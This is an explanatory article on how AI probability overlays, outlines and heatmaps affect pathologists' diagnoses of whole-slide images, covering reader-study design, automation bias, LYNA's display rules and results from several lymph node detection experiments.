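# AI probability overlays in digital pathology: what happens when pathologists read slides with model marks

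## How pathologists read slides and how studies test AI help

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of tissue under magnification. Many laboratories now scan these slices so that pathologists can read them on a screen. Software can then score each small area of the scan for the likelihood that it contains cancer or another target, such as a dividing cell. An AI probability overlay marks the high-scoring areas on the image with outlines, colours or boxes. The pathologist still makes the diagnosis. Whether the marks improve it depends on how pathologists use them as well as on how accurate the model is, so researchers mostly test this by giving pathologists the same slides with and without the marks.

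### From tissue to screen

A laboratory fixes tissue in formalin, embeds it in paraffin wax and cuts sections about four thousandths of a millimetre thick. The routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), turns cell nuclei purple-blue and most other material pink. Pathologists then work from low magnification to high, according to *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, a primer for computational researchers. At 2× or 4× they judge the overall architecture, such as the border of a tumour or patches of dead tissue. At 20× or 40× they look at single cells. Much of the job is therefore searching, which is awkward because the smallest targets are recognisable only at magnifications where the view covers a tiny part of the slide.

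A whole-slide image is a high-resolution scan of a glass slide. At a common resolution of 0.25 micrometres per pixel, tissue measuring 20 mm by 15 mm fills 80,000 by 60,000 pixels. The pathologist pans and zooms through the image with a mouse, as on an online map. In *Validation of digital microscopy*, Bertram, Stathonikos and colleagues (2021) reviewed comparisons of screen and microscope and found screen reading highly reliable overall, though scans have fixed settings and sometimes contain artefacts. Unless the scanner has captured several depths, the pathologist also cannot refocus on a doubtful cell.

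When an H&E slide leaves doubt, the pathologist can order immunohistochemistry (IHC), an extra stain in which antibodies attach to a chosen protein. For breast cancer in a lymph node, the usual target is cytokeratin, which the cancer cells contain and the surrounding lymphocytes do not. *Prognostic value of isolated tumor cells and micrometastasis of lymph nodes*, a study of bladder cancer, shows a node whose largest tumour cluster measured 0.045 mm. On H&E the cells resembled histiocytes, which are ordinary immune cells, but the cytokeratin stain picked them out. IHC adds expense and time, and its use varies. Dutch laboratories must use it on breast cancer sentinel nodes (the first nodes to which a tumour drains) that look clear on H&E. Six American pathologists who took part in a reader study, *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes* (Steiner, MacDonald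 and colleagues, 2018), said they used it in roughly 10% of cases.

### Lymph nodes, prostate biopsies and dividing cells

Most experiments with overlays concern one of three tasks. One is checking lymph nodes for cancer that has spread from elsewhere, which pathologists classify by the size of the largest deposit. A macrometastasis is larger than 2 mm, and a micrometastasis is larger than 0.2 mm but no larger than 2 mm. Anything smaller, down to single cells, counts as isolated tumour cells, as do up to 200 scattered cells. The boundaries matter for treatment because breast cancer staging does not count a node with only isolated tumour cells as positive.

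A pathologist reading a prostate biopsy looks for cancer and grades any that is found. The grade depends on how the tumour grows, which pathologists classify into Gleason patterns 1 to 5, although tumours on biopsy are almost always pattern 3 or higher. Pattern 3 consists of separate, well-formed glands. In pattern 4 the glands are fused, poorly formed or cribriform (sieve-like), and in pattern 5 the gland structure is largely lost. The Gleason score adds the most common pattern to the second most common, so a tumour that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7. Grade Groups condense the scores into five steps, which *Current grading of prostate cancer* (Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders, 2025) sets out as follows.

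| Grade Group | Gleason score | Typical growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 or less | Only separate, well-formed glands |
| 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Mostly well-formed glands, some pattern 4 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Mostly pattern 4 |
| 4 | 8 | Mixed: 4 + 4, 3 + 5 or 5 + 3 |
| 5 | 9 or 10 | Pattern 5, alone or with pattern 4 |

On a biopsy, even a trace of a higher pattern counts toward the score, so how a pathologist reads a small area can change the grade. For example, a biopsy might be 96% pattern 3 and 4% tissue that could pass for pattern 4 or 5. If the pathologist decides on 4, the result is Grade Group 2 and the patient may qualify for monitoring without treatment, but if the pathologist decides on 5, it is Grade Group 4, a high-risk cancer that needs treatment. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders, who give this example, describe such cases as part of daily practice.

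The remaining task is counting mitotic figures (cells seen dividing), which helps to grade breast cancer and several other tumours. Pathologists count in the hotspot, the area where divisions look most frequent, traditionally over ten high-power microscope fields. According to Ibrahim, Lashen and colleagues (2021) in *Defining the area of mitoses counting in invasive breast cancer*, ten fields cover from 1.26 to 3.74 square millimetres depending on the microscope, and agreement between pathologists is low. Using scans of 595 breast tumours, they chose 3 square millimetres as the best area because counts fell significantly in areas under 2 square millimetres, while areas of 4 or more took longer and added little. Pathologists can disagree about where the hotspot is and which dark nuclei in it are dividing, and an overlay could in principle affect both choices.

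### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Suppose a pathologist reads 100 slides, 20 with tumour and 80 without, and calls 15 of the slides with tumour and 4 of those without it positive. Sensitivity is the share of slides with tumour that are called positive, in this case 15/20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of slides without tumour that are called negative, in this case 76/80, or 95%.

Kappa measures agreement after a correction for luck. The pathologist in the example agrees with the truth on 15 + 76 = 91 slides, or 0.91. But a reader who made 19 positive calls at random would also agree with it often, simply because most slides are negative. The expected chance agreement is 0.19 × 0.20 for the positives plus 0.81 × 0.80 for the negatives, which comes to 0.686. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

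(0.91 − 0.686) / (1 − 0.686) ≈ 0.71

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same calculation can compare two pathologists when the correct answer isn't known, which is how researchers use it for grading. For ordered scales such as Grade Groups, they often prefer a weighted kappa, which counts a three-step disagreement more heavily than a one-step disagreement.

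### What pathologists miss under time pressure

The CAMELYON16 challenge, a competition held in 2015 and 2016 for algorithms that find breast cancer in lymph nodes, also tested pathologists. Eleven pathologists used a microscope to examine a test set of 129 glass slides from two Dutch hospitals. Of these slides, 80 had no metastases, 22 had macrometastases and 27 had metastases no larger than a micrometastasis. The pathologists had a flexible limit of about two hours for the whole set, and the median reader took 120 minutes, a little under a minute per slide.

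The eleven pathologists had a mean sensitivity of 93% for macrometastases but only 38% for micrometastases, and even the best of them missed more than a third of the micrometastases. Another pathologist read whole-slide images of the same 129 slides with no time limit and reached 89% on micrometastases. Steiner and colleagues cite this result as evidence that reading time affects sensitivity. The reading took about 30 hours, or 14 minutes per slide, which is too slow for any hospital. The pathologist still overlooked 27.6% of the individual tumour deposits, but usually classified the slide as a whole correctly despite these misses.

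Time alone can't account for the gap between 38% and 89%, because the comparison is between eleven people and one expert who had more than two years' experience of screen reading and the job of marking every metastasis. In the country where the panel worked, a node that looks clear on H&E goes on to IHC anyway, so there would normally have been a second chance to catch a miss. The six American pathologists in the Steiner study, reading a different set of slides without AI at roughly their usual pace, found 83% of micrometastases. The 38% figure is therefore best read as the result of fast reading from one stain, not as a measure of how often hospitals miss metastases.

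The panel's mean specificity was 98.5%, so its members rarely mistook normal tissue for cancer. The organisers scored "equivocal" answers as positive, so hesitation did not cause the misses. The readers seem to have missed small deposits mostly because they did not notice them, rather than because they did not recognise them. A mark that draws the eye to the right spot could plausibly help with that.

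### The crossover reader study

To test whether marks help, researchers usually run a crossover reader study, in which the same pathologists read the same slides with and without AI in separate sessions. In the study by Steiner and colleagues, for example, six pathologists read 70 slides both ways.

1. Other pathologists fix the reference standard, the diagnosis that the study treats as correct. Here three of them independently reviewed H&E and IHC images of every slide, and further review and measurement settled the three cases on which they differed.
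2. Chance decides which readers begin with AI and which begin without it. The slides came in blocks of 10 or 15 with a similar mix of diagnoses, so that fatigue late in a session would not fall on one kind of slide.
3. Each reader must commit to a diagnosis from a single H&E image: negative, isolated tumour cells, micrometastasis or macrometastasis. The readers had no IHC, no deeper sections and no view of the original tumour. If one wavered, the study administrator asked for the most likely category.
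4. A washout period follows, meant to let readers forget the slides. It lasted at least four weeks, during which the pathologists carried on with their normal work.
5. The readers see the same slides again in the opposite condition, and the researchers compare the two sets of answers.

Readers in this study were faster in the second session whether or not they had AI, by 12 seconds per micrometastasis slide and 23 seconds per negative slide, probably because they had got used to the viewer and the task. If everyone had used AI second, instead of in random order, that gain would have looked like a benefit of the software.

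How long a washout needs to be is less settled. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, looked at 68 radiology experiments open to memory effects and found a median gap of 14 days. Earlier work they cite found that readers recognized images slightly better than chance after a few days and had no conscious memory of them after 50 days. Nuutinen and Leskelä (2023), in *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, found washouts from a few hours to two months in studies of AI aids, and warned that readers may remember difficult cases for a long time. A very long gap can also be a problem, because a reader's diagnostic habits can shift in the meantime. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends at least four weeks in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). This guidance covers detection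 software in radiology, but its definitions carry over well to pathology.

Forcing a diagnosis makes answers easy to score, but it stops pathologists from ordering more tests before they decide, as they normally could. The Steiner study's only false positive came from an unaided reading. The pathologist said the next step would be to order immunohistochemistry, but had to choose and chose cancer. In practice, further testing would catch some of the errors in these experiments before they reached a patient.

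Researchers also enrich the slide sets, meaning that they include more positives, and often more difficult positives, than a hospital would see. Steiner and colleagues put micrometastases at 5% to 10% of clinical cases, so an ordinary run of 70 slides would contain four to seven of them, too few for a useful measurement. Their set had 19. Enrichment can bias results in more than one direction. If AI helps most on difficult slides, a set full of them will exaggerate the average benefit, as the FDA notes. Readers who sense that cancer is common may also search harder than they would at work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested this in mammography. Researchers slipped 100 test cases into the normal workflow, where about 1% of cases had cancer, and later showed them in a laboratory set where half did. Readers missed more of the cancers in the normal workflow.

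Enrichment also raises the share of positive calls that are correct. The pathologist in the example above was right in 15 of 19 positive calls, or 79%. That share would fall to 44% if only one slide in twenty had tumour and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

### When the reader sees the marks

In a concurrent read, the pathologist sees the AI output from the start. In a second read, the pathologist records a diagnosis first, then sees the output and may revise. The FDA pairs the crossover design with concurrent reading. A second read needs no washout because the pathologist can make both diagnoses in one sitting, but the reader spends extra time on each case and might find a lesion on the second look even without the AI. Readers who know that help is coming may also be careless in the first pass, which would make the software look more helpful than it is. As a remedy, the FDA suggests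 withholding the AI output for a random share of the cases and telling the reader which cases these are only after the unaided diagnosis.

Timing also matters for safety because of automation bias. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides this bias into two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as accepting a false mark as tumour. An error of omission is failing to act because nothing prompted the action, such as passing over a real lesion that the overlay left unmarked. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both kinds with software that warns of prescribing mistakes. Correct software cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more mistakes than people who had no alerts at all.

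In a second read, the pathologist searches the slide unaided before seeing the overlay. This offers some protection against omission but loses much of the time that an overlay might save. Concurrent reading can save that time only if the pathologist searches the unmarked tissue less thoroughly, or at least more quickly. High workload and time pressure, both common in busy laboratories, make automation bias more likely.

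## How model scores become marks on a slide

To score a whole-slide image, AI software first cuts it into small squares called patches. At each step after that, developers make choices that affect how many marks the pathologist sees and what those marks mean. Google's LYNA (LYmph Node Assistant, 2018), which Steiner and colleagues gave their six pathologists, is a useful example because its developers published most of these choices.

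### Scoring the patches

*Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images* (Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues, 2017) describes the method behind LYNA. The software discards the blank background and divides the rest into square patches of 128 by 128 pixels. Each patch is about 32 micrometres wide, enough to hold several tumour cells. An image of 80,000 by 60,000 pixels contains about 293,000 patches, most of them usually background. The study's slides had a median of 90,000 patches each. Only 2% of the patches on a typical slide with metastases contained any tumour, and only 0.01% did on the sparsest slide.

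The model that scores the patches is a small version of Inception V3, a standard image-recognition network. Liu and colleagues cut it from 20 million adjustable parameters to 300,000 and found that it performed about as well. For each square, the network receives a wider view, 299 pixels across, so the surrounding tissue can influence the score. The software scores each patch in eight orientations, using rotation and mirroring, and averages the results.

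The network learned from slides with the tumour outlined. A patch counted as tumour if even one pixel of its central square lay inside an outline. A high score therefore means the square probably contains some tumour, not that tumour fills it. Liu and colleagues also tried training the network to predict the fraction of each square that was tumour, but this worked less well, perhaps because it gave small tumours lower scores.

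Patch scores run from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of tumour. Because tumour patches are rare, Liu and colleagues drew tumour and normal patches equally often during training. If a model's scores are exactly right for that even mix, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the patch is tumour. On a slide where 2% of patches contain tumour, the starting odds are 2 to 98 instead of even, so the odds for the same patch fall to 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of roughly 16%. Developers can correct for this, or set their thresholds by testing the model on other slides. Without such a correction, the scores are better for ranking patches than for estimating each patch's chance of being tumour.

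### From scores to regions

The software arranges the scores by their position on the slide to make a score map, usually called a heatmap, in which each point represents one patch. *Applying Deep Learning to Metastatic Breast Cancer Detection* (Stumpe and Mermel, 2018) shows one from LYNA in which the tumour is red and the tissue around it, including an air bubble and streaks left by cutting, is blue. A score map can also yield a single score for the whole slide. Liu and colleagues used the highest patch score, which separated slides with and without tumour about as well as more elaborate methods did.

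To draw marks, the software needs a threshold, which has to be strict because a slide contains so many patches. If 0.1% of normal patches score above the threshold, a slide with 50,000 normal patches will have 50 false marks, assuming each patch is marked separately. The smallest amount of tumour on any positive slide in the Liu data was 20 patches, so the false marks could outnumber the true ones even if the model detected all 20. Reducing the false marks to one per slide would require an error rate of 0.002%.

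In practice, errors tend to cluster, because an out-of-focus area or a group of unusual cells can cover several patches, so there are fewer false marks than wrong patches. A stricter threshold reduces the number further but misses more tumour. The missed deposits are small ones. Liu and colleagues' model found all the macrometastases in their test, so its misses were among smaller tumours. A later evaluation of LYNA, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Breast Cancer Nodal Metastasis Detection* (2018), found 91% of individual tumours at a setting that averaged one false positive per patient.

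Developers can also try to reduce false marks during training. Camelyon16's *Harvard Medical School (BIDMC) and Massachusetts Institute of Technology (CSAIL), USA* describes how the team that won the CAMELYON16 challenge took extra training patches from areas that its first model had wrongly scored as tumour, and trained a final model on the enlarged set. The team then applied a threshold of 0.90 and reported the centre of each remaining region as a tumour location.

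Most overlays merge neighbouring patches above the threshold into one region. Take seven patches in a row with scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.60, 0.93, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.91. A threshold of 0.9 gives three regions, made up of patches 1 and 2, patch 4, and patch 7. A threshold of 0.5 also includes patch 3, which joins patches 1 to 4 into one region and leaves patch 7 as the other. The threshold changes both the apparent number and the apparent size of tumours on the slide. Liu and colleagues found that results from this kind of merging could vary by 10% to 20% with the threshold, and that it sometimes combined separate tumours that were close together.

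The researchers used a different procedure for their own tests. The software records the highest score on the map, blanks out everything within a set radius of it, and repeats until no score above 0.5 remains. Radii of four to six patches, or roughly 130 to 190 micrometres, worked about equally well. The procedure produces a list of points, which makes detections easy to count but does not show how far a tumour extends.

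A smoother map is not necessarily more accurate. When Liu and colleagues added a lower-magnification view to the model's input, the maps became smoother but the model detected no more tumour. Some of the specks in the rougher maps were real islands of normal tissue inside a tumour.

### LYNA's outlines and display rule

Steiner and colleagues sorted LYNA's predicted regions into two confidence levels. They outlined high-confidence regions, which were rarely false positives, in cyan. They outlined moderate-confidence regions, which included more of the tumours but also more normal tissue, in green. Both colours stand out from the pink and purple of an H&E slide.

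The outline ran 32 micrometres outside the predicted boundary to avoid hiding the tumour's edge, so it is a poor guide to size. A cluster measuring 0.18 mm counts as isolated tumour cells, but with 0.032 mm added on each side, its outline would be at least 0.244 mm across, in the micrometastasis range. The readers had a digital ruler for measuring the tumour itself.

LYNA did not show every region it found. If a slide had three or more high-confidence regions, the software outlined all of them and no moderate ones. If it had fewer than three, the software added the highest-scoring moderate regions until the total reached three. The rule works out like this:

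| High-confidence regions found | Moderate regions found | Outlines shown | Moderate regions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 moderate | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 3 moderate | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 high, 1 moderate | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 high | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 high | 5 |

The developers had noticed that when a slide had several false regions, they were often all of one kind, such as out-of-focus macrophages (scavenging immune cells) or the dark zones of germinal centres, which are normal parts of a lymph node. Without a cap on the number of outlines, a pathologist might have to dismiss the same harmless feature a dozen times and start to ignore the outlines. Real metastases on such slides typically scored higher than the vast majority of the false regions, so showing only the few highest-scoring regions removed mostly false marks. Of the 24 tumour-free slides in the study, 16 had no outlines.

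The cap carries a risk because it ranks regions by score, while the diagnosis depends on size. In the study, LYNA gave only moderate confidence to one small macrometastasis, whose cells looked bland and contrasted poorly with the normal tissue around them. If the same slide had also contained three tiny deposits with high scores, the cap would have hidden the macrometastasis. The pathologist would probably still have called the slide positive, but might have recorded a micrometastasis. False high-confidence regions could hide a real moderate-confidence one in the same way, and the pathologist might then call the whole slide negative. The outlines also don't show how many regions the cap has removed, so three green outlines could mean that LYNA found three moderate-confidence regions or thirty.

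### Predictions and explanations

An outline shows where the model's score was high, but not why. LYNA sometimes outlined giant cells, and such an outline looks the same as one around cancer, so the pathologist has to judge the tissue inside. *HistoBreastCAD*, a tool for breast tissue, colours each patch by its most probable diagnosis and makes the colour more transparent when the probability is lower. Its developers caution against reading this overlay as a formal explanation of the model's output.

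Many newer models learn only from a label for the whole slide, without outlines of the tumour. They give each patch a weight, called attention, that reflects how much the patch contributed to the slide's result. Maps of these weights can look much like probability maps. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales the weights from 0 to 1 within each slide before displaying them, so the top patch gets a 1 even on a slide with no tumour. A bright spot on such a map is bright only relative to the rest of that slide and cannot be read as a probability of cancer.

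Pathologists can confuse a map of a model's prediction with a map that explains it. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) showed prostate biopsies with both kinds of overlay to 15 pathologists in Augsburg. One overlay showed the predicted Gleason patterns, with red for pattern 5. The other showed which areas had influenced the prediction, and one version ran from blue for low influence to red for high. The pathologists found it hard to tell the prediction from its explanation, and they tended to take red as a sign of malignancy. For the two explanation methods they liked best, they mostly preferred maps that used the Gleason colours and showed one pattern at a time, choosing these in 31 of 44 evaluations for one method and 33 of 44 for the other.

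The study also gives a reason for caution about asking people which display they like, since a display can evidently be popular even when part of it is wrong. The general influence map for one method was mistakenly inverted, so it highlighted the areas with the least influence, but the method still ranked second of five. Its pattern-by-pattern maps may explain the ranking.

### Other displays

For grading, marks must show more than where the tumour is. Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, showed pathologists the unmarked biopsy next to a copy with the malignant glands outlined in yellow for pattern 3, orange for pattern 4 and red for pattern 5. The software removed small specks and assigned each gland a single pattern, which makes the copy easier to read but hides any mixed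 predictions within a gland. Pathologists also received the estimated percentage of each pattern, the Gleason score and the Grade Group. Keeping the marks on a copy leaves the original tissue unobstructed, but the pathologist has to look back and forth.

In *AI for pathologists*, Vazzano, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested Visiopharm's commercial lymph node tool, which uses the same three colours for a different purpose. Red means a high probability of cancer, orange an intermediate one and yellow a low one. A pathologist who moves between the two systems would have to remember that yellow means a less certain prediction in Visiopharm's tool but a less aggressive pattern in the other. In the Visiopharm tool, unmarked tissue stands for "no tumour", but it shows only that no region scored above the software's lowest threshold.

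A box around a single nucleus is the natural mark for a dividing cell. *Deploying YOLO for whole-slide mitosis detection* describes software that detects individual cells and also produces a heatmap of where the detections are concentrated. The heatmap helps locate the hotspot, and the boxes help in choosing which nuclei to count. Boxes can also change with magnification. A skin cancer tool in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence model for basal cell carcinoma* colours its boxes by probability at low power and prints the probability inside them at high power, when the surgeon can check the cells.

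Software can also label the whole slide, for example as "suspicious". Such a label can prompt a more careful look, but it can't shorten the search for a small deposit because it doesn't give a location. When the software marks a location, the pathologist can go straight there, and in some workflows the pathologist reads only the regions that the AI selected.

A label may also influence a diagnosis in ways that a map does not. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of X-ray images, participants saw a heatmap and then a yes-or-no diagnosis with a confidence percentage. When the AI was right, they were significantly more accurate after seeing the label than before seeing any AI output. The label always came last, so the results don't separate its effect from the heatmap's. The confidence percentages were not a reliable safeguard, since one wrong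 diagnosis came with 99.3% confidence.

### Does the choice of display matter?

In a pilot before their main study, Steiner and colleagues showed pathologists the full LYNA score map in a window beside the slide. The map did not save time the way outlines drawn directly on the slide later did. Those outlines cut reading time for micrometastases by about half. The developers concluded that a display should not distract pathologists with information they don't need.

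However, the pilot's side-by-side window put the information in a different place and also showed scores for all the tissue instead of a few selected regions. Either change could explain the lack of time savings. The Bulten study found that grading improved with a marked copy beside the original, but it doesn't settle the question because it had no group with marks on the original and did not set out to measure speed.

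Full heatmaps are still common. *Advancing open-source visual analytics in digital pathology*, a review of free software tools, found them in 17 studies, more than any other type of display. *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* describes a commercial lymph node assistant that places its heatmap over the slide. This avoids the separate window used in the LYNA pilot, but colour over the tissue can obscure the detail that the pathologist needs to check. One remedy is to let the pathologist turn the colours on, as in a hospital system described in *Closing the gap in the clinical adoption of computational pathology*, which opens the slide with a transparent layer. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted the same control, many of them so that they could form their own impression first.

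Newer comparisons have mostly measured opinions. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), which was not specific to pathology, participants rated boxes, heatmaps and a bare diagnosis on a five-point scale. Boxes scored 3.67 for being understandable, the bare diagnosis 3.24 and heatmaps 2.73. For practical use, boxes scored 3.55, the bare diagnosis 2.64 and heatmaps 2.42. These ratings are consistent with the LYNA pilot, but they don't measure how fast or accurately participants worked.

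The best display may also depend on the task. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* surveyed eight pathologists, all of whom were comfortable reviewing the AI output in general. Only five found the Gleason score output easy to interpret, and two did not.

FindATrial's *Making AI alerts help pathologists give more accurate diagnoses* describes a larger experiment under way at the University of California, Los Angeles. Researchers will randomly assign 250 practising pathologists to see either highlighted features alone or highlighted features with a suggested diagnosis, and will vary when the cues appear. They will measure where the pathologists look and whether their diagnoses become more or less accurate.

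## Repeat-reading experiments on lymph nodes

In their LYNA experiment, Steiner and colleagues reported accuracy and reading time separately for each type of slide, which shows where the outlines helped and where they didn't. The six pathologists had 1 to 15 years' experience after training. None specialised in breast pathology or routinely used digital slides, though five had taken part in the pilot. The 70 slides comprised 24 without tumour, 8 with only isolated tumour cells, 19 with micrometastases and 19 with macrometastases. The accuracy results exclude the 8 slides with isolated tumour cells because breast cancer staging does not count such nodes as positive.

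### Accuracy with LYNA's outlines

On the micrometastasis slides, mean sensitivity rose from 83% without LYNA to 91% with it, and five of the six pathologists improved. Each pathologist read 19 of these slides in each condition, for a total of 114 readings per condition, so the percentages correspond to 95 correct readings without LYNA and 104 with it. If LYNA had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.023).

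Six of the misses in each condition came from one slide. It had more than 200 tumour cells, enough for a micrometastasis, but they were scattered and formed no solid deposit. LYNA outlined some of them. Many pathologists said they could see isolated tumour cells or would order IHC, but none chose micrometastasis. The outlines could not help much because the right category depended on counting the cells. On the other 18 slides, misses fell from 13 to 4 with the outlines.

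The pathologists classified 18 of the 19 macrometastasis slides correctly every time. The exception contained the small tumour with bland cells, which LYNA marked with only moderate confidence. Four of the six pathologists called this slide negative without LYNA's green outline and all six did with it, so two pathologists recognised the tumour unaided but rejected it when it was outlined. The group also read the slide noticeably faster with LYNA. They had learned in training that green meant a less certain prediction and may have dismissed this one too quickly, but two changed answers are too few to establish a cause. Steiner and colleagues concluded that LYNA had no clear effect on this slide.

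The outline on this slide was in the right place, and the pathologists still judged the cells to be harmless. The slide is therefore also a counterexample to the idea that pathologists miss tumour mainly because they don't notice it.

LYNA outlined normal tissue on 8 of the 24 negative slides, and the pathologists dismissed these false marks in all 48 readings of those slides. Seven of the slides had only moderate-confidence outlines, and the eighth had a high-confidence outline around fat necrosis (dead fatty tissue). Each pathologist working with LYNA also had higher sensitivity and specificity than LYNA alone, which would not have happened if they had copied the outlines. The sample is small, though, and results with false marks were much worse in a later experiment on stomach cancer.

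The pathologists also rated how obvious each diagnosis was, from 0 to 100. With LYNA, the average rating for micrometastases rose from 63 to 84, close to the unaided rating of 90 for macrometastases. Ratings for other slides did not change significantly.

### Reading times and the 20% estimate

LYNA saved the most time on micrometastases, as these averages show:

| Slide type | Slides | Without LYNA | With LYNA | Time saved |
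|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 24 | 137 s | 111 s | 26 s (19%) |
| Isolated tumour cells | 8 | 145 s | 124 s | 21 s (14%) |
| Micrometastasis | 19 | 117 s | 61 s | 56 s (48%) |
| Macrometastasis | 19 | 39 s | 34 s | 5 s (13%) |

Only the time savings on negative slides and micrometastases were statistically significant. (The paper's discussion gives the saving on micrometastases as 52%, but that is the share of the unassisted time that remained.) This pattern makes sense because an outline saves little time on a macrometastasis, which is easy to find, but replaces most of the search for a micrometastasis with a quick check.

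On a negative slide, by contrast, the pathologist has nothing to find and can only save time by searching the unmarked tissue faster and deciding sooner to stop. Every slide with tumour in this experiment had at least one outline, so the experiment could not test what happens when a pathologist searches faster and the software has missed the tumour.

Practice made readers 23 seconds faster on negative slides in the second session than in the first, almost as much as the 26 seconds saved with LYNA. If everyone had used LYNA second, the apparent saving would have been about 49 seconds.

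The researchers estimated that LYNA would save about 20% of reading time on an ordinary workload, in which roughly 75% of slides are negative and 5% to 10% have micrometastases. They did not specify the remaining slides. If these are all macrometastases and micrometastases make up 10%, the calculation for 100 slides is:

| Slide type | Slides | Without LYNA | With LYNA | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
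| Negative | 75 | 10,275 s | 8,325 s | 1,950 s |
| Micrometastasis | 10 | 1,170 s | 610 s | 560 s |
| Macrometastasis | 15 | 585 s | 510 s | 75 s |
| Total | 100 | 12,030 s | 9,445 s | 2,585 s |

The saving is 2,585 of 12,030 seconds, or 21%, which reduces reading time from about 200 minutes to 157. With 5 micrometastases and 20 macrometastases, the saving is 20%, so the estimate doesn't depend much on the mix of positive slides.

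Negative slides account for three quarters of the time saving in the table. If LYNA saved no time on them, the total saving would be about 5%. A hospital whose pathologists kept searching unmarked tissue as carefully as before would therefore gain little speed from a tool like this, although they might still find more micrometastases.

The same arithmetic shows how much enrichment can exaggerate a time saving. On the experiment's 70 slides, the average time fell from about 106 seconds to 78, a saving of 26%.

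### Later experiments

Two later experiments also varied the order of the sessions. In *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a stomach cancer tool with six pathologists in Taiwan, who read 80 slides twice, two to three weeks apart. The software outlines each lymph node, labels it positive or negative, highlights the suspicious area and counts the nodes. The pathologists also had to report the counts, which is a substantial part of the work in stomach cancer, since operations at the main hospital yielded an average of 38 nodes.

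In *Artificial Intelligence Helps Pathologists Increase Diagnostic Accuracy and Efficiency in the Detection* (2024), Retamero, Gulturk and colleagues gave three pathologists 167 breast cancer slides, 69 of them with metastases. They deliberately included many difficult cases and left three weeks between readings. According to the abstract, the researchers randomised the reading order, but Paige, which makes the software, wrote in a summary that the unaided reading came first.

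In three experiments from 2026, all participants read the slides without AI first. Vazzano and colleagues had five pathologists and a trainee read 172 slides covering 12 tumour types, first on H&E alone, then with marks from Visiopharm software, and finally with IHC, with two weeks between rounds. The software had been trained only on breast and colon cancer. *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* describes four pathologists reading 105 slides from breast, colon, lung and skin cancers. In *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer*, Gorczynski, Tarján and Neittaanmäki trained a model on 66 slides from their hospital in Gothenburg and tested it with two pathologists on 29 others.

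A colorectal cancer pilot had a weaker design because it used different slides in the two conditions. Fayzullin, Savelov and colleagues (2026), in *Region‐Based Segmentation of Lymph Node Metastases in Whole‐Slide Images of Colorectal Cancer*, gave two pathologists 15 slides without marks and 15 other slides with a semi-transparent colour over the predicted tumour. Each set had seven slides without metastases, four with small metastases and four with more prominent ones.

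| Study | Cancer | Readers | Slides | Sensitivity, without AI → with AI | Time per slide, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner and colleagues | Breast | 6 | 70 | Micrometastases: 83% → 91% | Mean: 106 → 78 s |
| Huang and colleagues | Stomach | 6 | 80 | Micrometastases: 82% → 96% | Median: 161 → 111 s |
| Retamero and colleagues | Breast | 3 | 167 | 74.5% → 93.5% in two readers | Mean: 129 → 58 s |
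| Vazzano and colleagues | 12 types | 6 | 172 | 88.7% → 89.1% | Mean: 55 → 42 s |
| *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* | Four sites | 4 | 105 | 77.3% → 87.3% | Mean: 90 → 61 s |
| Gorczynski and colleagues | Bladder | 2 | 29 | 100% → 100% | Medians: 9 → 4.2 s and 12 → 4 s |
| Fayzullin and colleagues | Colorectal | 2 | 15 + 15 | 100% → 100% | Medians: 15 → 14 s and 25 → 22 s |

### Accuracy depends on the size of the deposits

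The overall sensitivities in the table are hard to compare because the slide sets contain different proportions of large and small deposits. The results agree better when split by deposit size. In the stomach cancer experiment, sensitivity for macrometastases was 99% without AI and 100% with it. For micrometastases it rose from 82% to 96%, and for isolated tumour cells from 68% to 96%. For LYDIA's readers, sensitivity rose from 95% to 98% for macrometastases, from 78% to 85% for micrometastases and from 40% to 70% for isolated tumour cells.

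Most of the overall improvement in LYDIA came from the slides with the smallest deposits. The published percentages fit a set of 30 macrometastases, 30 micrometastases, 15 slides with isolated tumour cells and 30 negatives. With four readers, the rise from 77.3% to 87.3% means 30 more correct readings out of 300 on the slides with tumour. Of those 30, 18 were on slides with isolated tumour cells, 8 on micrometastases and 4 on macrometastases. A set with fewer slides with isolated tumour cells would have shown a smaller gain from the same software and readers.

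None of the slides in the bladder cancer experiment had micrometastases alone, and both pathologists classified all 29 correctly with and without the marks. The marks did no harm on these slides, but accuracy had no room to improve.

Vazzano and colleagues' readers missed about 11% of the positive slides without AI, which left more room for improvement, but sensitivity hardly changed with AI. This is possibly because the study excluded cases with equivocal diagnoses and slides with artefacts or poor staining, so its set may have had fewer of the slides on which AI helps. The software was also used on many tumour types it had not been trained on.

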